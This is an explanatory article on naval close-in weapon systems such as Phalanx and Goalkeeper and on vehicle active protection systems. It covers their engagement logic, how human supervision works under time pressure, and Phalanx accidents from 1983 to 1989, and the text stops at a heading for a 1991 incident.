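# Close-in weapon systems and vehicle active protection systems as fully automatic defenses

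## Background: weapons that fire before a person can decide

A close-in weapon system (CIWS) is a short-range gun or missile mount that defends a ship against missiles and aircraft that have passed its other defenses. An active protection system (APS) defends a tank or other vehicle, using sensors to detect an incoming rocket or missile and countermeasures to stop it before it strikes. Both can find a target, assess it and fire without anyone approving the shot. Both are older than the diplomatic debate about autonomous weapons. The US Navy accepted its Phalanx gun into service at the end of the 1970s, while governments have debated autonomous weapons under a United Nations arms convention only since 2014.

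Low-flying anti-ship missiles prompted navies to develop close-in weapon systems (CIWS). In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-supplied missiles, and navies that already considered their air defenses too slow began looking for faster ones. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of twenty-eight air defense systems, cites an estimate that more than 45 states now operate a total of about 2,000 CIWS.

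### Guns, missiles, smoke and light

*Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from the US Navy's weapons center at Dahlgren, describes shipboard systems that use guns, missile launchers or a combination of the two. Phalanx, the most widespread, is a 20 mm rotary cannon with its own radar. SeaRAM keeps the Phalanx sensors but replaces the gun with a launcher for short-range missiles, which reach farther than the bullets. The US Navy has also used Phalanx on land to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds, and has mounted laser weapons on it. According to Kunstmann, these systems are automated because their responses have to "exceed human reaction times".

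Vehicle active protection systems are mainly divided into hard-kill and soft-kill. A hard-kill system physically destroys or damages the incoming munition, usually within meters of the vehicle. Most anti-tank rockets carry a shaped charge, an explosive that squeezes a metal lining into a thin jet that can pierce armor. The jet forms properly only if the charge goes off in the right way and at the right distance, so a hard-kill system can succeed by setting the charge off early or badly, without blowing the munition to pieces. The Russian Arena and the Israeli Trophy are both hard-kill systems.

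A soft-kill system makes the munition miss. It may hide the vehicle with smoke, or dazzle the sensors or the soldier guiding the missile. The Russian Shtora-1 uses strong infrared lamps to drown out the flare that some launchers use to track their missile in flight. Ships also use soft-kill defenses such as chaff, clouds of metallized strips that reflect radar and lure radar-guided missiles. Some lasers are soft-kill systems because they can only blind a drone's camera, but more powerful ones can burn through the drone.

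### How much time there is

The time available is the distance divided by the speed. Take an anti-ship missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, which a ship picks out at 2 kilometers:

2,000 m ÷ 300 m/s ≈ 6.7 seconds

The distance is reasonable for the last layer of defense. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* described Phalanx as built to destroy missiles within about one mile of the ship. A missile at this speed covers a mile in 5.4 seconds.

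For a vehicle, take a rocket-propelled grenade that leaves its launcher at 120 meters per second, the muzzle velocity of the Russian RPG-30, from 50 meters away:

50 m ÷ 120 m/s ≈ 0.4 seconds

Even at 200 meters, the effective range of that weapon, the same speed gives only 1.7 seconds. Both figures overstate the time available because they run until impact, and the defense has to detect the munition, select it as a target and intercept it some distance away.

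Human reaction time depends heavily on the task. The fastest kind is a simple reaction, in which a person presses a button as soon as a signal appears. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods et al., 2015) measured this in 1,469 adults in New Zealand and found a mean of 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the delays of the screen and the mouse. A person that fast could press a button before the grenade arrived, with under 0.2 seconds to spare. But they would be responding to any flash without deciding anything about it, which a sensor wired to a switch does better.

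Adding even a trivial judgment more than doubles the time. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production in a visual choice* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a companion experiment on the same community sample, in which volunteers pressed one button for a blue letter P and another for letters of a different color or shape. The mean response time rose to 550 milliseconds, by which time the grenade would already have hit, and about 6.5 percent of responses were wrong. These volunteers sat in a quiet room, knew exactly what to look for and got a new letter every second or two, so half a second is close to the minimum for telling one thing from another. *Shoot or Don’t Shoot?* describes an experiment in which police officers already had their guns aimed at the suspect. They still needed about 380 milliseconds after the suspect's first movement to return fire.

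Judging whether an aircraft or missile on a radar screen is a threat is much harder than reading a letter. *Air Threat Assessment*, by Liebhaber and Feher, lists eighteen cues that experienced US Navy air defense staff use. A person typically used six to thirteen of them for any one aircraft. The most important were where the aircraft came from and its reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange that identifies friendly aircraft and ships. After those came intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to a civil air lane and radar signature. Staff first guessed what kind of aircraft it was, then checked the cues against that guess, and they often explained away a cue that did not fit.

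*Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment* (Jorgensen and Strub, 1979) reports a 1975 US Army experiment that timed air defense crews at the consoles of a prototype command system. Crews took 208 seconds on average to identify a hostile aircraft and assign a weapon to it, and 57 seconds to identify a friendly one. These times include operating switches, handling messages and dealing with the queue of other aircraft on the screen, and the equipment is half a century old, so they don't measure the speed of human thought. They are still a better guide to how long an organized force takes to decide to fire than the time needed to press a button.

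| What people did | Mean time | Missile at 300 m/s covers | Grenade at 120 m/s covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed a button at a signal | 0.23 s | 69 m | 28 m |
| Returned fire with gun already aimed | 0.38 s | 114 m | 46 m |
| Told one letter from others | 0.55 s | 165 m | 66 m |
| Identified a friendly aircraft (crew) | 57 s | 17 km | far beyond its range |
| Identified a hostile aircraft and assigned a weapon (crew) | 208 s | 62 km | far beyond its range |

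A tank crew has no time to judge a rocket fired from 50 meters away. A ship's crew has time to say yes or no to what the machine has already worked out, but not to make the kind of assessment that Liebhaber and Feher describe.

### The settings on the console

A ship's crew chooses in advance whether the system runs in automatic or manual mode. In automatic mode, it fires by itself at any target that meets its engagement rules, which are fixed tests of speed, direction and range. Even in manual mode, the system finds and tracks the target and aims the gun, but an operator must give the order to fire. *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a U.S. Navy training course, says that the Phalanx operator in manual mode fires after the system has identified a threat and recommended firing.

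Standby means that the system has power but is not ready to fire, though it can look ready. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2025) describes it as a way of warming up the Phalanx. In 1987, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* put their Phalanx in standby about a minute before the first missile hit the ship, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

Hold-fire is an operator's command that stops or prevents firing. It matters most in automatic mode, where it is the operator's only remaining control over a particular shot.

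Both the manual and automatic settings carry risks. The *Stark*'s captain said he normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

### Three places for a person, and how one disappears

In manual mode, a person approves each shot. Under human supervision, the machine fires without approval while a person watches and can stop it. In a third arrangement, the person only switches the system on and sets its limits, which are the engagement rules and the engagement envelope (the space within which the system can fire). Writers on the subject often describe these arrangements as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

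Bode and Watts use a finer scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a person deliberates about a specific target before attacking. At the second, the person chooses from a list of targets the program suggests, and at the third, the person approves a target the program has chosen. At the fourth, the person has a limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth, the person has no part in it. These levels do not correspond exactly to the switch settings. Bode and Watts class manual mode as "in the loop", but the Navy's description of manual mode on the Phalanx matches their third level, which they class as "on the loop".

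More importantly, Bode and Watts argue that the levels are not stable under time pressure. A rule may require a person's approval before the weapon fires, but when the system works at machine speed, they say, that approval becomes in practice a veto with a time limit. The person no longer weighs whether to attack and has only a moment to object.

A supervisor may also have no time to veto a shot. To stop a wrong one, the supervisor has to notice that the system has chosen a target, see that the choice is wrong, and press something before the weapon fires. That is at least a choice reaction, which takes at least half a second on the figures above, while the grenade's whole flight takes only 0.4 seconds. A tank commander with a stop button is therefore a supervisor in name only. Any control over the shot came earlier, from the commander's decision to switch the system on and from whatever limits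 the designers and the army had set.

At sea, a supervisor can still veto the weapon's fire, but has little time to do so. Research on automated cars gives a rough idea of how quickly people step in. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), discusses a set of 520 cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to resume control, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the average time, the missile would cover 816 meters of its last 2 kilometers. The review notes that many people are much slower than the mean, and slow supervisors would step in far too late. A gun crew would probably be slower than these drivers, because the car warned its driver to take over, whereas a weapon that has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile gives no warning of the mistake.

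People can miss changes on a radar display even when they have more time to respond. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, put 51 students at a simulated frigate radar, where some aircraft turned hostile while the students were busy classifying others and launching missiles. The students had 15 seconds to act on each change. They missed about 13 percent of the changes, and about 15 percent when they had a table that logged every change. Eye tracking showed that they sometimes looked straight at the changed aircraft without registering the change. The students were not trained sailors, and a real crew divides the work, but the experiment suggests that a few extra seconds are not enough by themselves to ensure that a person watching the system can intervene.

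During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a land-based American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. That is still more time than the ship's crew has in the calculation above. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that the operator, nominally in control, "functioned as a witness".

The problem is worse in heavy attacks, which are what automatic modes are for. Jorgensen and Strub expected crews to work by hand until there were too many aircraft to handle, then switch to automatic while watching constantly and keeping the power to override. In their trials, the operators assigning weapons began to be overloaded at eight aircraft. In waves of 25 or more, crews completed the sequence for only about half of the aircraft they had identified, compared with about 70 percent in smaller waves.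 Under this plan, crews would therefore have to supervise the automatic system just when there were too many aircraft for them to keep up with by hand.

### Fixed rules and open questions

Most of these weapons identify targets by fixed rules. Engineers write the tests, and the weapon treats anything that passes them as a target, whatever it really is. With learned recognition, a program instead derives its criteria from many examples, so nobody can read a full list of what it will accept.

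If people cannot judge each shot, three questions matter more. The first is how navies and armies came to accept automatic firing, and why even campaigners against autonomous weapons have mostly not objected to it. The second is what limits the firing in practice, since people must set those limits hours or years beforehand instead of deciding at the trigger. The third is what harm has followed. Automatic defenses have hit people and aircraft they were never meant to hit, and missiles have hit ships whose automatic defenses did not fire.

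## Phalanx and Goalkeeper: how a shipboard gun finds, judges and fires at a target

Phalanx grew out of the US Navy's search for a defense against missiles like those that sank the *Eilat*. The Navy worked on a short-range missile and a gun at the same time. According to an essay on NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the Navy first tested the missile, an adapted Sea Sparrow, aboard a ship in February 1967, eight months before the sinking. So the Navy had already anticipated the threat, although fleet air defense still concentrated on piloted aircraft.

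The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) dates the proposal for the gun to 1968. General Dynamics built it around the M61 Vulcan, a six-barreled 20 mm cannon that American fighter aircraft already carried. The Navy put a prototype aboard USS *King* in 1973 and found that its performance and reliability needed more work.

NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* reports that in January of that year the Navy also tried a simpler approach on another ship, USS *Coontz*, fitting it with two Army anti-aircraft guns of the same caliber as Phalanx's. A sailor aimed one through a gunsight while shipmates telephoned him the range, and the ship's fire-control radar directed the other. The Navy eventually judged both guns ineffective against aircraft and removed them around 1977. The radar-directed gun did no better than the hand-aimed one, so this was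 hardly a clean comparison of manual and automatic aiming. The main advance in Phalanx was that its radar tracks the gun's own bullets as well as the target, and its computer uses the difference between them to correct the aim.

In 1975 the Navy mounted another prototype on the hulk of the destroyer USS *Alfred A. Cunningham* and fired several kinds of missile at it. The gun destroyed every missile before it reached the ship. In operational tests aboard USS *Bigelow* in 1977, Phalanx exceeded its maintenance and reliability goals. It also picked out small, missile-like targets against nearby islands under heavy radar jamming. Production began in 1978, with 23 systems for the US Navy and 14 for foreign buyers, according to an archived U.S. Navy fact file. The aircraft carrier USS *Coral Sea* received the first production guns in 1980.

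These trials showed that the gun could hit missiles and keep working. NavWeaps' accounts mention no trial of whether it would avoid firing at a friendly aircraft.

After Exocet missiles struck several British ships in the Falklands War of 1982, the Navy fitted a Phalanx to another hulk, USS *Stoddard*, and spent a year firing at targets that included missiles with live warheads. These tests also focused on hitting the target, and their lessons went into Block 1, a 1988 version whose radar searches from the horizon to straight overhead because some missiles dive on their targets. By 2007 the manufacturers had built about 900 systems for 22 navies.

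### One engagement, from search to cease-fire

A Phalanx mount carries its own search radar, tracking radar, computer, gun and magazine. It needs little from the ship beyond electric power, seawater for cooling and a compass heading. The crew controls it from a panel in the combat information center, where officers direct the ship's fighting, and there is a second panel near the gun.

The search radar turns 90 times a minute in the version NavWeaps describes, so it sweeps each direction every two-thirds of a second. A missile flying at 300 meters per second moves 200 meters between sweeps. The radar picks up the missile at about 10 nautical miles, and the computer begins a track, a running record of the missile's position, speed and heading. It compares the track with its engagement rules and gives the missile a priority. Block 1 can rank six threats at once.

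The tracking radar locks on at about 5 miles. It covers a much smaller patch of sky than the search radar but measures far more precisely. The whole mount turns to face the target, so the gun points at the missile well before firing.

In automatic mode the gun opens fire at about 2 miles, according to NavWeaps. In manual mode it fires only when the operator orders it to. The table shows how many seconds remain at each stage for a missile just below the speed of sound and for a supersonic one. The supersonic missile is assumed to travel half a mile per second, the low end of the range given in Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*.

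| Stage | Distance | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar starts a track | 18.5 km | 62 s | 23 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 s | 12 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 s | 4.6 s |
| Missile reaches the gun's maximum effective range | 1.5 km | 5 s | 1.9 s |
| Gun loses most of its effect | 0.5 km | 1.7 s | 0.6 s |

These figures assume that the radar finds the missile as early as it can. The crew then has about a minute to notice a subsonic missile, but only about 12 seconds of that remain once the gun starts firing.

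The distance at which the gun opens fire looks odd beside its effective range, which NavWeaps gives as 1,490 meters. The difference comes partly from the bullets' flight time. They leave the barrel at 1,113 meters per second, and the missile keeps coming while they fly. For the first bullet to meet a subsonic missile at 1,490 meters, the gun has to fire when the missile is about 1.9 kilometers away, or one nautical mile:

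1,490 m + 300 m/s × (1,490 m ÷ 1,113 m/s) ≈ 1,890 m

This ignores air resistance, so the real distance would be somewhat greater. Even so, if a gun opens fire at 3.7 kilometers, its first bullets meet the missile almost 3 kilometers out, where they have little chance of hitting.

Early bullets can still help with aiming. In a process called closed-loop spotting, the tracking radar measures where the stream of bullets is going and where the missile is, and the computer moves the gun to bring the two together. Phalanx can therefore measure and correct the error caused by slightly misaligned sights. An ordinary radar-directed gun fires at where it computes the target should be, so the same misalignment makes it keep missing by the same amount.

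According to NavWeaps, the third round out of the barrel is usually on target. If so, the computer aimed well to begin with, because closed-loop spotting could not have corrected the aim that early. At 75 rounds a second, the third round leaves less than three hundredths of a second after the first, which has traveled only 30 meters by then and is more than a second from the missile. The National Research Council gives a less favorable description, saying that the gun scatters its shells by design to make up for pointing errors and has limited capability against a maneuvering target.

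Finally, the computer checks whether the target has been destroyed. It counts a missile as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar or abruptly changes speed and course as it breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat or stops. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older Navy fact file, lists ceasing fire among the automatic functions, so in automatic mode the system both starts and stops firing by itself.

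The check can go wrong because a wrecked target may still be falling toward the ship. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx fired again at a drone it had already hit, and its rounds killed an officer on another ship. Even when the check is correct, debris can still hit the ship. Phalanx fires solid metal rounds, which either set off the missile's warhead or damage its body so that the rush of air tears it apart. The National Research Council considers only setting off the warhead effective at short range. If a missile traveling at 300 meters per second breaks up 500 meters away, its debris can reach the ship in under two seconds.

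### Twenty-one seconds of ammunition

A full magazine holds 1,550 rounds, and the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second:

1,550 rounds ÷ 75 rounds/s ≈ 20.7 seconds

The first production guns carried fewer rounds, about 990, but fired more slowly, at 50 a second, so they could fire for almost the same time.

The number of missiles the gun can engage with one magazine depends on when it starts and stops firing. If it fires continuously while a subsonic missile closes from 3.7 kilometers to 500 meters, it uses about 800 rounds, and the magazine lasts for two missiles at most. If it fires only the bullets that will meet the missile between 1,490 and 500 meters, it fires for about 4 seconds and uses about 310 rounds, so the magazine lasts for five missiles. An early kill saves ammunition in both cases. Block 1 saved some ammunition by matching the length of the burst to the type of target.

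Crews can rarely reload during an attack. Two sailors took 10 to 30 minutes to refill the original gun, and later versions still take several minutes. Defense Industry Daily describes a full magazine as enough for several engagements. Firing at a false target therefore wastes ammunition the ship may need, even if the bullets hit nobody. Ten seconds of shooting at chaff or a flock of birds uses nearly half the magazine.

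The gun also has to be in working order. According to NavWeaps, a Navy readiness database recorded Phalanx as available only 72 to 81 percent of the time in fiscal years 1997 to 1999, although it performed well on the *Bigelow*.

### The tests a target must pass

The U.S. Navy's public fact file on Phalanx, *MK 15* (2021), lists threat evaluation among the gun's automatic functions but doesn't give the criteria. The best source for the usual published list of three tests is NavWeaps, which is unofficial. Other sources give the same list in almost the same words, so they add little support.

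First, the target must be getting closer. The computer discards anything whose distance from the ship is increasing.

It must also be able to hit the ship. An object flying straight at the ship obviously can, but one on a course that would miss might still turn. The computer takes account of the object's heading and speed to work out whether it could. NavWeaps gives no formula, but the basic geometry is simple. An object with speed *v* and maximum sideways acceleration *a* has a tightest turning radius of *r = v²/a*. If it is at distance *R* and its course points away from the ship by an angle *θ*, an immediate turn can bring it onto the ship as long as

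*R ≥ 2r sin θ*

A missile flying at 300 meters per second and turning at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity, has a turning radius of about 1.8 kilometers. At 3.7 kilometers, where the gun may open fire, it could reach the ship from any approaching course, but at 2 kilometers it could not if it were heading more than 33 degrees away from the ship. A test of this kind would therefore rule out passing objects only when they were already close. A fighter jet can turn that tightly too, so a friendly one passing a few kilometers away could easily count as able to hit the ship.

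The last test is speed, which must fall between a minimum and a maximum, both adjustable by the operator. A higher minimum keeps the gun from firing at helicopters and light aircraft, but it also excludes slow drones. The speed test cannot distinguish a fast jet from a subsonic missile, because the two can fly equally fast.

All three tests concern motion rather than identity, so a friendly jet flying low and fast toward the ship can pass them all. The two cues that mattered most to the air defense staff in Liebhaber and Feher's study were IFF replies and where the aircraft came from. Phalanx doesn't recognize IFF replies, and none of the three tests covers the aircraft's origin.

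Leaving IFF out of a last-ditch weapon makes some sense. Neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder sends a friendly reply, so silence doesn't prove that a target is hostile. But a friendly reply would be a good reason not to shoot, and the original Phalanx had no way to use one.

The National Research Council notes that the Navy built Phalanx to work alone and later connected it to larger combat systems on some ships. One of these, the Ship Self-Defense System, combines IFF replies with tracks from several radars before it assigns a weapon. It can recommend an engagement to an operator or, in its own automatic mode, fire the ship's weapons. The connection therefore provides better information about the target but doesn't necessarily require a person to approve firing.

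### What the crew can limit

The choice of mode matters most. The Navy's fact file does not mention who may order automatic mode. On the *Stark*, the captain normally kept the gun in manual mode.

A crew that has chosen automatic mode can still intervene. The U.S. Navy's training course describes a manual override that lets the operator break off an engagement, and hold-fire serves the same purpose. If the operator takes one second to react after the gun starts firing, the gun will have fired about 75 rounds, which neither control can stop.

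The crew can also narrow the speed limits or leave the gun unloaded, though they have to do either in advance. A captain who expects friendly helicopters can raise the minimum speed, but nobody will adjust it for one particular aircraft in the last few seconds.

Software and mechanical stops keep the gun from firing into its own ship's structure, but they don't protect neighboring ships. The bullets can travel about 5.5 kilometers, and in 1991 a Phalanx that fired at chaff hit the battleship USS *Missouri* some 5 kilometers away. The captain has to manage that danger by tracking friendly ships and not leaving the gun in automatic when they are in the line of fire.

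### A gun that follows an airliner

In May 2023 a video on Twitter showed a Phalanx aboard a US Navy ship turning to follow what appeared to be a Boeing 737. Sailors near the camera laughed and shouted "No!" The gun didn't fire. SlashGear's *Viral Video Shows U.S. Navy Weapon System Targeting A Civilian Plane* found other clips of Phalanx guns following aircraft, so the behavior is evidently common.

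The sight of the gun following an airliner is alarming mainly because the gun and the tracking radar share a mount, so the barrel follows any aircraft the radar tracks. A radar on a separate mast could track the same airliner without anyone on deck noticing. Tracking shows that the system has found an object worth measuring. The gun can fire only if it has ammunition, the object passes the engagement rules, and the mode allows the shot.

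SlashGear guessed that the gun was in a "semi-automatic" mode that requires a person's approval, which corresponds to manual mode in the Navy's training course. That is plausible, but the video doesn't show which mode the gun was in. The gun might have been unloaded, or the airliner might have failed one of the tests for a target. An aircraft stops being a target as soon as it begins to move away from the gun.

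The video looks less harmless if the gun lacked only a person's approval to fire. In that case, the airliner had met all of the machine's criteria for a target, and in automatic mode the gun would have fired once the airliner came within range. Whether this was the case depends on the airliner's course and the speed limits set for targets that day, neither of which is public.

### Goalkeeper, AK-630 and SeaRAM

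Goalkeeper, built in the Netherlands by the company now called Thales Nederland, is the main Western rival to Phalanx. It uses a bigger gun, the seven-barreled 30 mm cannon from the American A-10 attack aircraft, and fires 4,200 rounds a minute. Defense Industry Daily suggests that its heavier projectiles may help stop fragments of a supersonic missile from hitting the ship, which would address the weakness of Phalanx's 20 mm round at short range.

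Phalanx bolts onto any clear piece of deck. Goalkeeper extends below the deck, so it needs more space and takes much more work to install. That helps to explain why Goalkeeper remains a distant second in sales.

Goalkeeper also has its own search and tracking radars and can go from detection to firing without an operator. This seems to contradict the Navy's fact file, which describes Phalanx as the only close-in weapon system in service that performs all these functions by itself.

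The Soviet-designed AK-630 is a six-barreled 30 mm gun whose radar is mounted elsewhere on the ship. The radar can direct the gun automatically, or an operator can aim it through an optical sight. Because the gun and radar are separate, one radar can direct two guns, but a single hit on the radar can then leave both without automatic aiming.

SeaRAM, the missile-firing version of Phalanx, carries eleven missiles. The National Research Council gives the missile's best intercept range as 0.8 to 5 kilometers, so it reaches farther than the gun but is less effective close to the ship. The missile steers itself after launch. The original version first homes on the radar signals that the attacking missile sends out, then switches to the attacker's heat, and a later version can use heat alone. Because the ship does not correct the missile's path the way the Phalanx gun corrects its stream of bullets,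 the operator's last useful chance to intervene comes before launch.

| System | Ammunition | Usual figure for reach | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | 20 mm solid rounds | 1.5 km | Orders each firing in manual mode; watches and can stop it in automatic |
| Goalkeeper | 30 mm rounds | about 2 km | Can leave the whole sequence to the machine |
| AK-630 | 30 mm rounds | about 4 km | Leaves aiming to the radar or takes over with an optical sight |
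| SeaRAM | Guided missiles | 5 km | Can intervene before launch; the missile then steers itself |

The range figures are only roughly comparable because makers and navies define effective range differently. A gun that can fire a shell 4 kilometers may have little chance of hitting a missile at that distance.

### What Phalanx has shot down

Phalanx has probably fired at more incoming weapons on land than at sea. In 2004 the US Army asked for a defense against the mortar rounds and rockets falling on its bases in Iraq, and trailer-mounted Phalanx guns arrived the following year. They fire explosive rounds that self-destruct in the air, because solid bullets would come down on the base or the surrounding town. Other radars help find incoming mortar rounds and rockets, and an alarm sounds so that people can take cover.

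NavWeaps reports that by 2008 a spokesman for Raytheon, which makes Phalanx, had credited the land version with defeating 105 attacks. There are few outside tests to compare with the company's count. According to Defense Industry Daily, in 2020 Taiwan dropped a plan to buy three of the guns after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation data existed.

The clearest success at sea came on 30 January 2024, 44 years after Phalanx entered service. The Houthi movement in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile that came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* in the Red Sea. Ziezulewicz (2024) reported in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* that a senior defense official confirmed the ship's Phalanx shot it down.

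The official would not explain why the missile got so close to a destroyer with several longer-range weapons, and the report doesn't state which mode the gun was in. At 300 meters per second, the missile would have covered that last nautical mile in about six seconds. An operator waiting at the button could have seen the panel's recommendation and ordered the gun to fire in that time, so the interception doesn't prove that the gun was in automatic mode.

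The Navy bought Phalanx for last-moment defense, but a ship may stop a close threat with a different gun. In June 2025 two attack drones came within a mile of another destroyer, USS *Thomas Hudner*. A missile destroyed the first, but by then the second was too close for the ship's missiles. The ship's combat management system selected the 5-inch deck gun, which hit with its third shot when the drone was a few hundred feet away, according to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel*.

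The same caution applies to the 2026 fighting with Iran, because most reports credit ships rather than particular weapons. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the destroyer USS *Spruance* shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles, but doesn't name the weapon. *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026) says that USS *Frank E. Petersen Jr.* "warded off scores" of missiles and drones. The Navy's own account, in Seapower Magazine's *USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. returns to Hawaii from 10-month deployment* (2026), describes the ship's work against ballistic missiles and gives no number of kills. Destroyers carry longer-range missiles for most of this work, so adding these totals to Phalanx's record would be a mistake.

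The best evidence that close-in guns fired in that war comes from 7 May, when Iran attacked three destroyers passing through the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, announced that Iran had launched missiles, drones and small boats at USS *Truxtun*, USS *Rafael Peralta* and USS *Mason*, and that US forces had intercepted the attacks. Unnamed officials told CBS News, in a report reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, that the ships had fired their 5-inch guns and close-in weapon systems over several hours. The officials did not credit the close-in guns with a particular kill or say which mode they were in. Some of the firing may not have been automatic, because an operator picks the target when Phalanx shoots at a boat.

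## Accidents with Phalanx guns, 1983 to 1996

Between 1983 and 1996, two people died in separate exercises with Phalanx guns, a frigate's gun hit an American battleship, a cruiser's gun went off in Pearl Harbor, and a Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American jet. Automatic firing does not explain all five accidents. Published accounts give the gun's mode in only one case, and in at least two others, having a person approve every shot would have made no difference.

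### USS *Antrim*, 10 February 1983

USS *Antrim*, a frigate less than a year and a half in service, sailed from Florida to Norfolk for weapons tests and training. On 10 February, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Antrim II (FFG-20)*, a target drone skipped off the sea and struck the ship. The accident started fires in the wardroom and among the electronics, and killed a civilian instructor.

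The *Chronology of Naval Accidents 1945 to 1988*, an edited copy of Arkin's *Naval accidents, 1945-1988* (1989), adds that the *Antrim* was firing her Phalanx at the time. The instructor died of burns after fuel left in the drone caught fire. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *USS Antrim (FFG-20)* says he was asleep in his bunk.

The usual account is that the gun destroyed the drone close to the ship and the wreckage bounced off the water. That may well be right, but neither the Navy's history nor the chronology records a hit, and the Navy's history doesn't mention Phalanx. Enough fuel reached the ship to feed a fire that killed a man, so a good part of the drone probably arrived in one piece. Solid 20 mm rounds could have crippled it without breaking it up, or they could have missed.

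If the gun did hit, it succeeded at the task the Navy had set it and a man still died. A drone that loses power keeps most of its speed during the second or two it takes to fall. Suppose it is flying at 200 meters per second, 15 meters above the sea:

√(2 × 15 m ÷ 9.8 m/s²) ≈ 1.75 s

200 m/s × 1.75 s = 350 m

Air resistance would shorten that distance and a skip off the water would lengthen it. So a drone that the gun cripples in the last few hundred meters can still reach the ship.

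The gun's mode made little difference in this accident, because the drone would have stayed on the same path if an operator had fired at the same moment. The fatal decision came earlier, when someone let a fueled drone fly on a course that could end at a crewed ship.

A test of the gun doesn't strictly need such a course, because Phalanx also accepts targets that would miss the ship but could still turn toward it. On the simple turning-circle geometry of the previous section, an object at distance *R* with turning radius *r* passes that test if its course would miss by no more than *R²/2r*. Take a drone at the gun's maximum effective range of 1,490 meters, and suppose the computer allows for a speed of 300 meters per second and a 5 g turn, which gives a radius of about 1,840 meters:

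(1,490 m)² ÷ (2 × 1,840 m) ≈ 600 m

A drone aimed to pass 600 meters from the ship would still have counted as a target, and its wreckage would probably have fallen well clear of the ship. The 600-meter figure is only a rough guide because the real formula is not public. A passing drone is also a less realistic target, because it moves sideways across the gun's view much more than a missile aimed at the ship does.

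Even if the Navy tightened its range rules after 1983, they still allowed drones to fly straight at crewed ships thirty years later. In November 2013, a control team at Point Mugu, California, launched a drone directly at the cruiser USS *Chancellorsville* to test the ship's defenses. The control system malfunctioned and the drone hit the hull, leaving two sailors with minor burns, according to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*. This was not a Phalanx accident, but Navy Times' *Cruiser sailors awarded for heroism after drone strike* (2015) called it the most serious incident with a target drone since the *Antrim*.

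### USS *El Paso* and USS *Iwo Jima*, 11 October 1989

The second death occurred during a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk. At about 4:30 on a Wednesday afternoon, something from the Phalanx aboard the amphibious cargo ship USS *El Paso* hit two people aboard the amphibious assault ship USS *Iwo Jima*. Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, 32, the *Iwo Jima*'s navigator, died. The other sailor was in good condition in a hospital two days later. Some later accounts wrongly date the accident to 13 October; the press reported Kirtley's death on the 12th.

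At first the Navy said only that unidentified objects from the gun, either shrapnel or projectiles, had struck the two. According to later accounts, the gun hit a drone, then fired at it again as it fell toward the sea, and the second burst struck the *Iwo Jima*'s bridge. That has become the standard explanation, but it is based on retellings, not on any published Navy finding.

This account fits the way the gun works. A crippled drone that is still coming toward the ship still passes the test for approaching objects, and the computer may not detect the abrupt change of speed and course that it treats as a kill. The gun would also lower its barrel as it followed the drone down. When the drone is 1,500 meters away and 150 meters up, the gun points nearly 6 degrees above the horizon, so its rounds would pass over a ship a short way beyond the drone. By the time the drone reaches the water,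 the gun is firing almost level, at about the height of a ship's bridge.

Stray rounds from the first burst might also have reached the *Iwo Jima*, or rounds might have ricocheted off the sea. In all of these explanations, the *Iwo Jima* was within range and close enough to the line of fire for some rounds to hit her. The gun cannot identify ships beyond its target, so the people running the exercise were responsible for keeping ships out of the way.

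An official report might settle what happened, but *JAG Manual Investigations*, a Navy list of its investigations, has only two entries for 1989, the turret explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa* and the collision of the destroyer USS *Kinkaid*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Accidents Since World War II Resulting in Fatalities* lists no deaths connected with Phalanx. It omits both Kirtley and the instructor aboard the *Antrim*, though it includes several accidents that killed one person and a steam accident aboard the *Iwo Jima* a year after Kirtley's death.

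There is also no documented change to gunnery ranges. In mid-November 1989 the Navy halted normal operations so that every unit could spend two days reviewing safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Suspends Operations to Review Safety* reported that at least ten significant accidents since October had led to the order, and its examples don't include the *El Paso*. The Navy's top admiral, Carlisle Trost, said the accidents had "no common thread". During those two days, crews may have discussed the danger of firing near other ships, but the order covered everything from fighter jets to shore bases.

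### USS *Jarrett* and USS *Missouri*, 25 February 1991

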